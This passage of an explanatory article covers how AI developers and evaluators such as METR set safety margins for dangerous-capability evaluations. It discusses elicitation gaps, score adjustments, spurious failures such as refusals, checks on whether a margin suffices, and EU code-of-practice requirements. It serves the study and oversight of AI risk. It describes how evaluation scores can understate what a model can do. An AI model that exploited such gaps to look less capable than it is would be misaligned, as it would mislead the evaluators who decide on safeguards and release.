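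In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel proposed forecasting such improvements in terms of the equivalent increase in training computation. They described their work as preparation for experiments and acknowledged that it involved a lot of guesswork. Such a forecast could include a trend, which a simple average of past gaps leaves out, but estimating a trend takes even more data than estimating an average.

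### Safety margins in practice

METR's protocol doesn't use an uncertainty term like Nordtest's. It moves the score in the direction of the expected error, which is closer to a correction:

1. Run the model on the tasks and combine the results into one score.
2. Adjust the score for further elicitation, additional training or other changes that could follow.
3. Compare the adjusted score with thresholds for the action under consideration, such as releasing the model.

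The size of the adjustment depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. A developer that publishes the weights has to allow for other people's fine-tuning. The adjustment is smaller if the developer keeps the weights secure and plans to test again soon, although METR also considers the possibility that the weights are stolen.

METR sets no fixed margin. It points to its GPT-4 experiment for rough estimates of the gap, and says it has no overall mapping from scores to precautions that it feels able to defend. Its one firm figure is a deliberately cautious limit of a one-hour horizon. For models below that limit, METR considers it unlikely that any of the actions it discusses would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even with a further fourfold increase in effective training computation. METR does not separate out an allowance for elicitation within this limit. If elicitation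 really can be worth 5 to 20 times the training computation, it could matter more than the fourfold increase.

The choice of past gap can change whether a developer needs extra safeguards. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer needs them for any model that could solve 50% of a set of tasks, and that its new model scores 30%. With METR's gap of 8 points, the adjusted score is 38%, and even the one-sided limit of 47% is below the threshold. With the ARC-AGI-3 gap, the adjusted score is 67%, and the developer needs the safeguards. METR recommends repeating runs until the 95% interval is clear of the threshold, but more runs reduce only the sampling error, so they would not settle which gap to use.

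An evaluator can base part of the margin on the model's own failures instead of on other models. In its elicitation guidelines, METR asks evaluators to read the failed attempts and look for "spurious" failures, which a small fix would remove on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. The evaluator may fix the fault and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. If 8 of 70 failures in a set of 100 tasks were spurious, counting them as successes would raise the score from 30% to 38%. This allowance is based on the model and tasks being evaluated, but it leaves out the gain from any technique that would improve the model's reasoning in general, because no particular failure would reveal it.

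METR also asks evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient, and suggests two ways to check this later. Another team can try to improve the model's performance substantially, or someone can compare the projected performance with what agents built on the model eventually achieve. METR regards a month of failed attempts by a developer's own team as moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But it cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress in building agents may later make such gains easy.

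The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to quantify a safety margin that accounts for past gaps or limitations in model evaluations, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A sample framework from METR (2025) also calls for "appropriate safety margins". To put a number on either margin, a developer would need a set of past gaps and a scale, and would face the problems described above.

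The code also includes requirements meant to narrow the gap. Elicitation methods must be at least state of the art and match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these requirements with what eight developers reported about their 2025 models. For one model, it lists flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and, in some evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, results that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Such measures raise the score but do not estimate how much higher it could go, so a developer that reports them still has to choose a margin.

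These documents date from 2024 and 2025, so they do not show what margins developers apply in 2026. To judge a margin in a newer framework or system card, a reader needs the measured gaps behind it, the models and tasks they came from, and the scale used. A margin of 10 points based on software tasks could be larger than necessary for a model that has already had months of elicitation on similar tasks, and much too small for a model that has been tried with only one harness.
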